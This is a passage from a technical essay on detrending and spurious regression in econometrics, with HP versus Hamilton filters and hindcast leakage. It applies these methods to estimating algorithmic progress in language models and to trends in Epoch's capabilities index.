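Here β is the effect of x, γ is the drift per year, and e is noise unrelated to x or t. An analyst can estimate β by regressing y on x and t together. Or the analyst can fit a straight line in t to y and another to x, subtract each line from its variable, and regress what remains of y on what remains of x. According to the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, the two methods give exactly the same estimate of β in any sample. Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh published this result in 1933, and Michael Lovell extended it in 1963.

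The theorem holds because a regression on x and t estimates β only from the part of x that a line in t can't predict. That part is uncorrelated with t, so it doesn't matter whether y still contains its trend. Detrending x alone therefore gives the right coefficient too, but detrending y alone doesn't. For example, let t be 1, 2, 3, 4 and x be 1, 3, 2, 4. If y = 2x + t, then the true β is 2 and y is 3, 8, 7, 12.

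| Detrended before regressing y on x | Estimated β |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2.80 |
| Both | 2.00 |
| Only x | 2.00 |
| Only y | 0.72 |

Without detrending, the regression attributes some of the drift to x. Detrending only y has the opposite effect, and a short derivation shows how large it is. Measure x and t in standard deviations from their means, and let ρ be their correlation. When t rises by 1, x rises by ρ on average, so the line fitted to y has a slope of βρ + γ. Subtracting that line leaves

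ỹ = β(x − ρt) + e.

The covariance of ỹ with x is β(1 − ρ²), and the variance of x is 1, so the regression gives β(1 − ρ²) instead of β.

In the example, ρ is 0.8 and the estimate is 36% of the true effect. It falls to 19% at ρ = 0.9 and 2% at ρ = 0.99. The drift γ doesn't appear in the result, so the estimate shrinks just as much when y has no drift of its own. More data won't correct this, but adding t to the final regression restores the full β.

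The theorem also requires removing the same kind of trend from x and y, with both trends fitted to the same observations. If an analyst subtracts a straight line from x but a more flexible curve from y, part of the effect disappears again. This mistake is easy to make when someone else has already adjusted the outcome.

### Measurement error after detrending

Detrending both variables correctly can still leave the estimate of β imprecise. When the correlation between x and time is ρ = 0.9, detrending removes 81% of the variance of x, so the standard error of β is 2.3 times as large as it would be if x were unrelated to time. A regression that includes t has the same problem because it uses the same information.

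Measurement error makes this worse because detrending removes much of the signal but hardly any of the noise. Suppose the true x has a variance of 1, the recorded x also contains random errors with a variance of 0.1, and y has no trend of its own (γ = 0).

| | Variance of true x | Variance of errors | Estimate as a share of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before detrending | 1 | 0.1 | 1/1.1 = 91% |
| After detrending | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.19/0.29 = 66% |

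In a regression on x and t, the time trend picks up much of the missing effect. Its coefficient is 0.31β here, although the true value is zero. The same thing can happen in estimates of AI efficiency that include both a time trend and training compute.

Ignoring a real trend can distort the estimate less than removing it. If β is 1 and γ is 0.3, the estimate of β is 1.15 without detrending and 0.66 with it. If γ is 1, the estimate without detrending is 1.73, and detrending is the better choice. To decide whether to detrend, an analyst needs some idea of how large the measurement errors are.

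### Regressions between unrelated series

So far we have treated the trend as a fixed line. Many economic series behave more like a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. A random walk can drift a long way in one direction without any underlying trend.

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each with 50 values, and regressed one on the other. Researchers usually call an effect significant if its t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, is above about 2 in size. This should happen by chance in about 5% of cases, but it happened in about three-quarters of these regressions. The t-statistics averaged 4.5 in size, instead of the expected 0.8. Granger and Newbold calculated that the threshold would have to be 11.2 to bring false findings down to 5%.

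They then regressed one random walk on up to five unrelated ones, and repeated the regressions using the changes from one period to the next.

| Number of explanatory series | False findings, original series | Average corrected R², original series | False findings, changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 8% |
| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | 4% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 2% |
| 4 | 95% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 6% |

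R² is the share of the variation that the regression explains. The standard formulas treat the errors at different dates as independent. In a random walk, each value is close to the one before, so 50 observations contain much less information than 50 independent ones would. A longer series doesn't solve the problem, because the t-statistics tend to grow with its length.

Granger and Newbold recommended using changes, also called first differences, for any series whose neighbouring values are strongly correlated. They gave the example of a British study that explained consumption in 1947–1962 using the money stock and autonomous spending. The corrected R² was 0.99 for the levels and −0.03 for the changes. That drop is a good reason to distrust the regression on levels, but it doesn't prove that the variables are unrelated. Taking differences also magnifies measurement error, because each change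 contains the errors of two observations. Granger and Newbold didn't think differencing would always work, and suggested fitting both levels and changes and interpreting the results together.

### False cycles from a straight line

Subtracting a straight line from each series doesn't solve the problem either. By the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, this gives the same coefficient as adding time to the regression, and the errors are still correlated over time. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable*, found spurious correlation between pairs of detrended random walks. Standard tests also tended to find a time trend in a random walk that had none, and a common correction for correlated errors only partly helped. The detrended series had only about 14% as much variation as the original, so the line appeared to explain a lot of the variation.

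Detrended data can also look cyclical. Nelson and Kang calculated in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (1981) that a detrended random walk appears to have a cycle lasting 0.83 times the length of the sample. The apparent cycle would last 33 years in forty years of data and 66 years in eighty. A cycle that gets longer whenever the sample does is therefore probably an artefact of detrending.

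### The Hodrick-Prescott filter

Few economists believe that an economy grows along a perfectly straight line for decades. Robert Hodrick and Edward Prescott proposed a more flexible trend around 1980, and it became one of the most widely used in macroeconomics. Their filter splits a series y into a trend g and a cycle y − g by choosing the values of g that minimise

Σ(y_t − g_t)² + λ·Σ[(g_t − g_(t−1)) − (g_(t−1) − g_(t−2))]².

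The first sum penalises distance from the data, and the second penalises changes in the trend's growth rate. If λ is zero, the trend equals the data, and as λ grows, the trend approaches a straight line. For quarterly data, Hodrick and Prescott considered a 5% cyclical deviation and a change of an eighth of a percentage point in growth to be moderately large. They squared the ratio of the two to get λ = 1,600, which most economists still use.

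*Effects of the Hodrick-Prescott filter on trend and difference stationary time series* (Cogley and Nason, 1995) showed that this filter can create business cycles in data that have none. *Detrending and financial cycle facts across G7 countries* (Schüler, 2018) found that versions of such filters meant for longer financial cycles can multiply the variance of 20- to 30-year cycles by up to 204.

*Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (Hamilton 2016, published in a journal in 2018) is the best-known criticism of the filter. Hamilton applied it to US stock prices and consumption, whose quarterly changes are hard to predict from past changes. The filtered series were highly predictable, both from their own past and from each other. He also estimated the smoothing parameter λ for a range of economic series, using the statistical model under which the filter would be optimal. The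 estimates were around 1 or lower, far below the 1,600 normally used for quarterly data.

As an alternative, Hamilton regresses each quarterly value of a series on four consecutive earlier values, the latest from two years before. The prediction is the trend, and the prediction error is the cycle. For a random walk, the cycle is almost the same as the change over two years.

### The replies to Hamilton

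In *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, Moura (2022) applied Hamilton's own test to both filters. The table gives the correlation between neighbouring quarters.

| Series | Stock prices | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly changes | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Hodrick-Prescott cycle | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Hamilton cycle | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Hamilton's filter creates at least as much persistence as the one he wanted to replace. For a random walk, two-year changes measured one quarter apart share seven of their eight quarterly steps, so their correlation is 0.875. A one-year horizon would lower this to 0.75, and Moura sees no compelling reason to prefer two years. Hamilton's trend also follows the data with a two-year delay, so it can keep rising well into a recession.

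Hodrick (2020) replied with simulations in *An Exploration of Trend-Cycle Decomposition Methodologies in Simulated Data*. He generated 5,000 artificial histories of US output for each of six processes, each history 289 quarters long, and measured how closely each filter's cycle matched the true one. The table shows the average correlations for three of the processes. The last of them, Clark's model, has a growth rate that changes slowly and unpredictably.

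| Simulated process | Definition of the true cycle | Hamilton filter | Hodrick-Prescott filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Two-year forecast error | 0.979 | 0.660 |
| Smooth trend plus a cycle | The cycle in the simulation | 0.741 | 0.887 |
| Clark's model | The cycle in the simulation | 0.510 | 0.651 |
| Clark's model | Two-year forecast error | 0.831 | 0.762 |

Hamilton's filter does best on a random walk, but a random walk has no separate cycle, so Hodrick had to use Hamilton's definition of one. The last two rows are more informative. They use the same simulated data, but which filter does better depends on how the cycle is defined, so much of this debate is about what the filters should estimate.

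Franke, Kukacka and Sacht (2024), in *Is the Hamilton regression filter really superior to Hodrick–Prescott detrending?*, also favour the older Hodrick-Prescott filter over Hamilton's for US output. They first tested both on a straight trend with a regular 9.5-year cycle. Hamilton's filter recovered a cycle with only about a fifth of the true amplitude, shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The Hodrick-Prescott cycle had the right timing but only three-fifths of the true amplitude. In more realistic simulations, the Hodrick-Prescott filter did better still when its smoothing parameter, λ, was seven to twelve times the usual 1,600.

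This λ is roughly 10,000 times the value Hamilton estimated. His statistical model treats the cycle as pure noise from one quarter to the next, so it assigns any slump lasting several quarters to the trend. Franke and colleagues simulated cycles that last for years, so they needed a much smoother trend to separate it from the cycle. Neither value of λ is right for every series, and the replies don't refute the finding that the filter can produce spurious cycles.

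### How later data leak into a hindcast

A hindcast is a forecast that uses only the data available at some past date and is checked against what happened later. Detrending the whole series first breaks this rule, because the estimated trend at each date then depends on later observations.

Even a straight-line trend can cause this problem. In the earlier example, where the yearly index is 10, 13, 14 and 17, year 3 is 0.6 below the trend. If the fourth value were 14 instead, year 3 would be 0.6 above it. A rule that predicts a large rise whenever the index is below its trend would look successful in both cases, but only because the trend was fitted using the fourth value. If the trend is fitted to the first three years alone, year 3 is 0.33 below it regardless of the fourth value.

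The Hodrick-Prescott filter is two-sided, meaning it uses data from both before and after each date. For quarterly output, Hodrick describes the trend as depending mainly on about five years of data in each direction. Hamilton uses the 2008 stock market crash to show how later data affect the trend. The two-sided trend in stock prices was nearly flat through the 2000s, so prices in early 2009 look temporarily low. Someone using only the data available at the time would have judged much of the fall to be permanent.

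A one-sided filter avoids the leak. The analyst runs the ordinary filter on the data up to each date and keeps only the last value of the trend. But Wolf, Mokinski and Schüler (2020), in *On adjusting the one-sided Hodrick-Prescott filter*, warn that the resulting cycle differs from the two-sided filter's. With λ = 1,600, the one-sided filter leaves 8% of the variance of 17-year movements in the cycle, compared with 1% for the two-sided filter. It also removes about a fifth of the variance of the fast movements that it should keep.

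Wolf and colleagues bring the one-sided filter closer to the two-sided filter by lowering its λ to 650 and multiplying its cycle by 1.1513. These changes don't remove the delay that any one-sided filter introduces. A fair hindcast also has to use the data as published at the time, because agencies often revise their figures later.

### Structural models on filtered data

A structural model has parameters that describe how an economy works, such as how long the effects of a new technology last. Many of these models describe movements around a steady state, so economists filter the data to remove trends before estimating the parameters. If the filter changes the data in a way the model doesn't account for, the estimates reflect the filter as well as the economy.

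Moura's figures illustrate how large this error could be. Suppose an economist assumes that a fixed share of each deviation in consumption carries over to the next quarter, and estimates that share from the correlation between neighbouring quarters. With the Hodrick-Prescott cycle, the share is 0.81, so a shock loses half its effect in 3.3 quarters. The Hamilton cycle gives a share of 0.90 and a half-life twice as long, at 6.6 quarters. If consumption is close to a random walk, as its quarterly changes suggest, both half-lives are wrong because most shocks are permanent.

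Fabio Canova showed in 1998 that different filters give different business-cycle facts. Craig Burnside replied that this needn't be a serious problem when economists compare a model with data, because they can apply the same filter to the model's simulated output. A random-walk model's filtered output would then also show high persistence, matching the filtered data. Moura agrees with Burnside and notes that Dynare, a widely used modelling program, calculates filtered statistics for simulated models. In a 2010 paper on estimation with persistent data, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Serena Ng also recommended applying the same transformation to the model and the data.

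Filtering both sides removes the mismatch but can't restore lost information. Once the filter has removed slow movements, a permanent shock and one that fades over twenty years may look too similar to tell apart.

### Modelling the trend and the cycle together

The alternative is to leave the data unfiltered and estimate the trend and the cycle in one model. The simplest version adds t to a regression. Peter Clark's more flexible 1987 model, which Hodrick used in his simulations, describes US output as a trend plus a cycle. The trend's growth rate follows a random walk, and the cycle depends on its own last two values. The analyst estimates all the parameters together, including how much the growth rate varies, so does not have to choose λ in advance.

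Hodrick fitted this model to US output from 1947 to 2019. Estimated trend growth fell from almost 0.95% a quarter in the 1950s to 0.53% after the 2008 financial crisis. The model's cycle had a correlation of 0.786 with the Hodrick-Prescott cycle. In 1993, Andrew Harvey and Albert Jaeger also found that the two approaches gave similar results for US output, but not for Australian output. They argued that the smoothness of a trend is an empirical question that a joint model can help answer.

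A joint model still depends on its assumptions. Clark's model treats shocks to the trend and shocks to the cycle as uncorrelated, but Morley, Nelson and Zivot later found that the data generally reject this assumption. The standard tests for choosing a model can also mislead. Hodrick simulated Clark's model, in which the growth rate follows a random walk, 5,000 times, and the test rejected the random walk every time. Economists therefore often have to rely partly on theory when choosing a trend, and should check whether their conclusions hold under other plausible choices.

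Later data can leak into a hindcast even with joint estimation. Economists usually plot the smoothed trend, which uses the whole sample. For a hindcast, they have to re-estimate both the parameters and the trend using only the data available at each forecast date.

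## Separating algorithmic progress from growth in compute

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance, because they keep improving their algorithms and data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. A rate of 3x a year means a model trained a year later needs a third of the compute to do equally well. Developers also use several times more compute every year, so new models are usually better for both reasons. To estimate algorithmic progress, an analyst has to separate its effect from the effect of the added compute.

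Suppose a model's capability depends on its training compute F and its release date t:

capability = k·ln F + a·t

Here k is the gain from compute, and a is the yearly gain from better algorithms when compute stays the same. If leading models gain T units a year while their compute grows by a factor of G, then T = k·ln G + a. The yearly saving in compute is e^(a/k), which equals

efficiency gain = e^(T/k)/G.

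T and G are fairly easy to measure, but k is not. T is 0.55 a year on the capability scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and G is 5 according to Epoch AI's latest figure for yearly compute growth in the largest language models. With these values, the efficiency gain is 3x a year if k is 0.20 and 20x a year if k is 0.12.

By the detrending theorem in the last section, if an analyst regresses capability on both compute and date, the estimate of k comes only from models that used unusually much or little compute for their time. There are few such models, and they may be unusual in other ways. Errors in the compute estimates also push the estimate of k towards zero, which makes algorithmic progress look faster.

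### An estimate from published losses

The usual starting point is the work of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected over 400 language models from about 200 papers published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on one of three standard text collections. They then took the Chinchilla formula and let both of its terms shrink with the publication year Y:

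L = (A/N^α)·e^(−α_year·(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β)·e^(−β_year·(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year. In this formula, better algorithms have the same effect as a larger model or more data. The ratio β_year/β is the yearly growth rate of "effective data", and α_year/α is the yearly growth rate of effective model size. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the sum of the two rates is the growth rate of effective compute. Ho and colleagues left out the irreducible loss E because they couldn't estimate it reliably from their data.

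Much of the work was in choosing the data. Only about 231 models came with a loss, a date, a parameter count and a dataset size. Ho and colleagues kept at most three models from each paper, which removed about 50 more. In the version published at a conference later that year, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also list the kinds of model they excluded because these probably scale differently:

- models that look up stored text while predicting, or keep a cache of recent words
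- compressed or pruned models
- models whose design came from an automated search
- distilled models, which learn from the outputs of another model.

They gave priority to the models with the lowest loss when a paper reported ten or more. This selects on the outcome, which could bias the trend if such papers became more or less common over time. The bias is probably small, because they got similar results when they included all the models from each paper and allowed for the correlation between those models.

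Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that predicted held-out models well. In the first version of the paper, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7x reduction per year. For the published version, they rechecked the data and corrected some errors, and the halving time fell to 6.1 months, or 3.9x per year. Across several versions of the formula, the median halving time was 7.5 months, or 3x per year, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months, or over 100x to 1.4x per year.

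The result depends heavily on the data exponent β. The first version has β = 0.040 and β_year = 0.036, so effective data grew by a factor of e^0.9, or 2.5x a year, while effective model size grew only 6%. The published version has β = 0.030 and β_year = 0.038, which raises the growth in effective data to 3.6x a year, mostly because β is 0.01 lower.

Ho and colleagues say that better algorithms and larger scale arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Their estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000x between 2014 and 2023, but they note that they never directly observe a gain as large as 10,000x in their data.

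### Why a lab's algorithms affect its choice of data

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the 2024 estimate may be biased in a way that more data wouldn't fix. The formula makes efficiency depend only on the date, so every lab has equally good algorithms in any given year. This is hard to believe. Whitfill therefore adds a term ε for how far a lab's algorithms are ahead of or behind the average for that date. To keep the algebra simple, he assumes that the model is infinitely large and that E is zero, which leaves only the data term:

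ln L = ln B − β·ln D − β_year·(Y − Y₀) − β·ε

Nobody observes ε, so the analyst has to leave it out of the regression. This can bias the estimates if ε is related to the size of the dataset. The two probably are related, because a lab can test its algorithms in small experiments before it decides how much data and compute to use.

Dataset size could be positively or negatively correlated with the quality of a lab's algorithms. Labs with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, because both require good engineering. The regression then attributes part of the algorithms' effect to data, so it overestimates β and underestimates algorithmic progress. Alternatively, a lab with better algorithms may lead the field with a modest dataset while its rivals use far more data to catch up. The regression then underestimates β and overestimates algorithmic progress.

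Whitfill derives the size of the bias in a large sample. Let g be the yearly growth of ln D, V the variance of ln D after removing its time trend, and c the covariance between ln D and ε. The error in the estimated rate β_year/β is

bias = −(β_year/β + g)·c/(V + c).

By his theorem, the bias has the opposite sign to c if datasets and algorithms have both been improving, more data helps, and c is greater than −V. The detrended variance V is in the denominator, so the bias grows as dataset size follows the calendar more closely. If the true rate is 0.45, g is 0.95 and c is a quarter of V, the estimate is 0.17. Halving V while keeping c the same would lower the estimate to −0.02, and an analyst would conclude that there had been no algorithmic progress.

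To see how large the bias might be, Whitfill simulated losses using the actual dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper. He set β to 0.37 and the true rate to 0.45, which he describes as 45% a year (1.57x with compounding). He varied the correlation between ε and ln D and ran 1,000 simulations for each value.

| Correlation between algorithms and dataset size | Estimated rate | Yearly gain in data efficiency |
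|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 1.2x |
| No bias | 45% | 1.6x |
| −0.5 | 93% | 2.5x |

Whitfill warns against taking these magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on how much labs' algorithms differ, which he had to guess. Still, the simulation shows that a moderate correlation could more than double the estimate or cut it by almost two-thirds.

### Whether the overstatement is ninefold

Whitfill also roughly estimates the size of the bias. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithms the same can't be affected by this kind of selection, and they give a β of about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the 2024 paper. Since the estimated rate is β_year/β, he suggests that it may be about nine times too high. He calls this a first-pass argument and says that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

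A ninefold cut in the exponential rate would reduce the total gain between 2014 and 2023 from 22,000x to about 3x. There are two good reasons to think that selection explains only part of the gap between 0.04 and 0.37.

The first comes from Whitfill's own equations, which imply that a regression gets the sum β_year + β·g right even when it gets both parts wrong, because the sum is the total yearly fall in ln L. His simulated averages match his formula if g is about 0.95, which means datasets grew about 2.6x a year. The sum is then 0.036 + 0.040 × 0.95, or 0.074. If the true β were 0.37, growth in data alone would have lowered ln L by 0.35 a year, almost five times the total, so algorithms would have had to get much worse to offset the difference.

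Second, the two exponents apply to different shares of the loss. In the Chinchilla formula, 0.37 applies only to the data term, and most of the loss is irreducible. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the data term is 19% of the loss for a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter with 10^19 FLOP, so 1% more data lowers the whole loss by about 0.07%. In the 2024 fit, which has no irreducible loss, the same increase lowers the loss by at most 0.04%, or about 0.02% if the size and data terms are equal. Measured by their effect on the whole loss, the two fits differ by a factor of roughly two to four.

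Ho and colleagues' own explanation for the low exponent is the range of compute in their data. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and over much of that range the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws have similar slopes, so the small Kaplan exponents can't easily be distinguished from the larger Chinchilla ones. They also considered the missing E as an explanation but gave it little weight, because adding E hardly changed the exponents. This check is weak because, as they also say, their estimates of E are poor.

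A smaller bias in β would still change the estimated rate of progress a lot. The next table shows the rate for different true values of β, with the total yearly fall in ln L fixed at 0.074. It uses Whitfill's simplified model, so the rates are only rough.

| True value of β | Yearly gain in data efficiency |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4.6x |
| 0.04 (as fitted) | 2.5x |
| 0.05 | 1.7x |
| 0.06 | 1.3x |
| 0.07 | 1.1x |

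The 2024 estimate could therefore be well off in either direction, even if the ninefold figure is wrong.

### Slopes within model families

One way to reduce the selection problem is to estimate k from models that share the same algorithms. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues did this with model families, which are sets of models that one developer trained in different sizes using the same recipe. They used the formula

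capability = k·ln F + b,

where b measures the quality of a model's algorithms. Within a family b should be constant, so the slope of capability against ln F gives k. They averaged k over the families, calculated b for every model with a compute estimate, and measured how fast b rose among the leading models. Dividing that yearly rise by k gives the logarithm of the efficiency gain.

Only three model families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series and with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among models that set a new record for capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the efficiency gain was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

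| Family used to estimate k | k | Gain among capability leaders | Gain among algorithm leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 5x (2–10) | 8x (6–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4x (1–10) | 4x (3–6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x (7–50) | 30x (20–40) |
| Average k | 0.168 | 6x (1–50) | 9x (3–40) |

The last column follows the models with the highest b so far instead of those with the highest capability. This raises the central estimate from 6x to 9x, and most of the difference is probably because the two figures measure different things. The 6x figure is for the most capable models, some of which got there by using a lot of compute, whereas the 9x figure is for the most efficient training methods at any scale.

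The second frontier is also more vulnerable to bias, because b includes any error in the compute estimate. If an analyst underestimates a model's compute by a factor of three, its b rises by 0.18, or about seven months of progress at the 6x rate. Models with underestimated compute are more likely to set a record for b, so the record tends to rise as more models come out, even if algorithms don't improve.

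The choice of family has a much larger effect, from 4x to 20x. All three rows estimate the same quantity using the same trend, so if one value of k applies to every model, at least some of the rows are wrong. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 estimate, but they found no strong reason to exclude it. Distillation could have explained the low k, since it would make the small models better than expected from their own compute and so flatten the slope. However, as far as Ho and colleagues know, Meta didn't distil the smaller Llama 3.1 models.

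Ho and colleagues did drop distilled models from the main analysis. A distilled model benefits from the compute used to train its teacher, which isn't counted in the compute of its own final training run. Dropping these models makes sense for estimating how capability depends on final-run compute, but developers often don't say which of their models are distilled. OpenAI's o3, for instance, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. When Ho and colleagues kept the distilled models, they could add a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and the central estimate was 5x a year. The filter therefore seems to matter much less than the choice of family.

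Ho and colleagues also tried two ways of estimating k from all models with known compute. These show clearly what the within-family slopes are meant to avoid:

- They fitted capability against compute and ignored the date. Recent models have both more compute and better algorithms, so this credits compute with some of the algorithmic progress. It gave a k of 0.22 and an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year among capability leaders. They expected this estimate to be too low.
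- They fitted capability against both compute and date. The efficiency gain was 20x a year, with an interval of 7x to 40x, which implies a k of about 0.12. Errors in the compute estimates would bias this result upwards, and so would the selection Whitfill describes if labs with weaker algorithms make up for them with more compute.

The within-family estimate of 6x is between these two and is better justified than either. It is still based on 12 models from one company, and it depends on the assumption that other developers get the same return on compute.

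### How quickly later models catch up

An analyst can avoid estimating k by fixing a level of capability and tracking how the smallest amount of compute used to reach it falls over time. Ho and colleagues did this as a check, using overlapping ranges of capability 0.3 units wide. In each range, they started with the first model to reach it and kept only later models that used less compute than any before them. Across the ranges, the yearly fall in compute varied from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x. They consider the method unreliable because each range contained only 6 to 12 models.

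This approach can easily give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models gives an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 240 million, per year.

The same method gives algorithmic progress of 16x to 60x a year for models from 2023 to 2025 when capability is measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. This calculation includes distilled models but excludes all models except those whose compute Epoch AI considers known with confidence or likely to be about right. It fits a separate line at every five points on the index. The median slope is 16x a year, and an average with subjective weights is 57x.

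Some critics suspected that the high figure was due to two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers seemed to have used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient algorithms. Leaving out both models lowers the weighted average only to 44x and doesn't change the median.

A better reason for caution is that the slopes range from 2x to 30,000x a year. The steepest is for a score of 45, where six models span less than seven months. Without that level, the weighted average would be about 25x, so the median is the safer number. The rule about compute estimates has an even larger effect at the top of the index. Including models with less certain estimates brings in Grok 4 and raises the slope at a score of 50 from 2x to more than 10^16 a year.

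Several other features of the data probably make catch-up look too fast:

- Recent models may have had more preparation for the benchmarks.
- Many recent models reason at length before they answer, so part of the cost has moved from training to use.
- If an efficient closed model reached a level early but has no compute estimate, leaving it out makes the first known model look more expensive and the later fall steeper.
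- Keeping only the model with the least compute favours models whose compute has been underestimated.

Even without these biases, catch-up would probably be faster than the 6x within-family estimate, because a follower can distil an existing model, train on its outputs and copy methods that are known to work. Dropping distilled models would therefore bias an estimate of how soon a smaller developer could match today's best model. The follower's advantages are much less relevant to how far the best models would improve if compute stopped growing, because the leading lab has no stronger model to learn from.

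### Controlled experiments

Experiments can settle some of these questions because researchers choose both the algorithm and the compute. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, changing one component at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the network encodes word order. They then measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

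Most of the changes individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7x, but all the changes together saved only 7.9x, so multiplying the gains reported in individual papers would exaggerate progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other studies that the innovations they didn't test add less than another factor of ten. The total for small models is therefore less than 100x, far below the 22,000x implied by the 2024 estimate.

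They found most of the missing progress in improvements that save more compute at larger scales. The main one is the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a loss of 3.4 above the irreducible part, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. Extrapolating to the compute of leading models in 2023, they estimated that the switch saved 352x and that moving from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla law saved another 3.7x. With the smaller improvements, the total is 3,360x, or about four-fifths of 22,000x on a logarithmic scale.

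This agreement with the 2024 estimate is encouraging, but it depends on extrapolating far beyond the scaling experiments, whose largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters. The total also leaves out gains from better training data and tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens), because Gundlach and colleagues considered the published estimates for these too uncertain.

If the compute an algorithm saves grows with scale, algorithmic progress has no single rate. Developers adopted the Transformer once, but its advantage over the LSTM kept growing as they trained larger models. A regression on date attributes that growth to a steady stream of new ideas, although much of it came from using more compute. This growth would disappear if progress were measured against a modern Transformer instead of an LSTM. The distinction matters most for forecasts in which compute stops growing,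 because this part of algorithmic progress would then stop too.

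## Best-so-far scores and the question whether AI progress sped up

Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on how fast capability grows, and the measured growth rate depends on how the data are prepared. Epoch AI combined scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), kept only the models that set a record, and looked for a point where the slope changed. It found that the growth rate almost doubled in 2024.

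### How Epoch builds the index

The ECI uses the S-curve method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Some models were tested on both old and new benchmarks, which lets Epoch compare models that have no benchmark in common. The current version covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes scores for 32 from other leaderboards and for 14 from developers' own reports.

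Epoch sets the ECI scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models came out about 1.13 years apart, so by definition the index rises by 17.7 points a year between them. We can learn about the pace of progress only by comparing this rate with the rates in other periods. One unit on the original paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points.

Before fitting the curve, Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on each benchmark if it has results at different settings, such as several levels of thinking effort. Much of the difference between settings is real, but some of it is luck. If five settings were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the highest would on average be 2.3 points too high. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often have several effort levels, while older models usually don't. Taking the highest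 score could therefore make the trend slightly too steep around the time reasoning models appeared.

Epoch also corrects for faulty questions. It found errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and in 40% of those in Tier 4. A perfect model could score only 57% on Tiers 1–3 and 60% on Tier 4, so Epoch rescales scores to make these maximums 100%. If a model also has a score on the corrected second version, Epoch uses only that score.

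The correction for faulty questions stretches the top of the scale, while the correction for chance stretches the bottom. With a score s and a maximum m, the rescaled logit is ln(s/(m − s)). When m is 57%, a rise from 5% to 10% counts for 1.06 times as much as it would without rescaling, and a rise from 40% to 50% for 2.7 times as much. The joint fit also estimates each benchmark's slope, which absorbs part of the stretch, but late gains still count for more relative to early ones. Without the correction, strong models would appear to stall as they approached 57%. If Epoch overestimated the error rate, late progress would look too fast. If the true maximum were 65%, for example, the rise from 40% to 50% would count for about 50% too much.

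Epoch drops models with fewer than four benchmark scores. When Ho and colleagues loosened this rule in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, more models got surprisingly high or low capability estimates. The low estimates don't affect a best-so-far series, but each high one can become a false record. False records flatten the trend if they come early in the series and steepen it if they come late. The rule can also temporarily lower the end of the trend by excluding a strong new model that has only two or three scores in its first weeks.

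The index also leaves out models from before 2023, which have few scores. Selecting by release date wouldn't change the slope if progress had been steady, but when Ho and colleagues added the earlier models, growth fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year, and the speed-up in 2024 fell from 1.95x to 1.7x. The lower growth rate averages over a longer period that seems to have included slower years, although the early estimates rest on about 100 scores.

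### Why the best score rises without progress

Suppose many models are equally capable and their measured scores differ only because of random error. The best score so far still keeps rising as more models come out, because each new model is another chance for a lucky result. The table shows the average best score when the errors follow a normal distribution. The third column is for a 50-question test on which every model has a true score of 50%. The last column is for an ECI of 150 with a standard error of 1.5 points.

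| Number of models | Best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Best score on a 50-question test | Best ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 61% | 152.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 68% | 153.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 73% | 154.9 |

If the spread between models is real, as it was for the largest training runs, the rise in the record is correct.

On the 50-question test, an analyst could mistake 7 points of luck for progress. This bias matters most for small tests, short periods and leaderboards with hundreds of entries. Best-so-far series for a single benchmark also tend to contain few points. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted growth curves to the best-so-far scores on five benchmarks, each with only 7 to 10 records. The best-fitting curve for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, levels off at 104%, above the maximum possible score.

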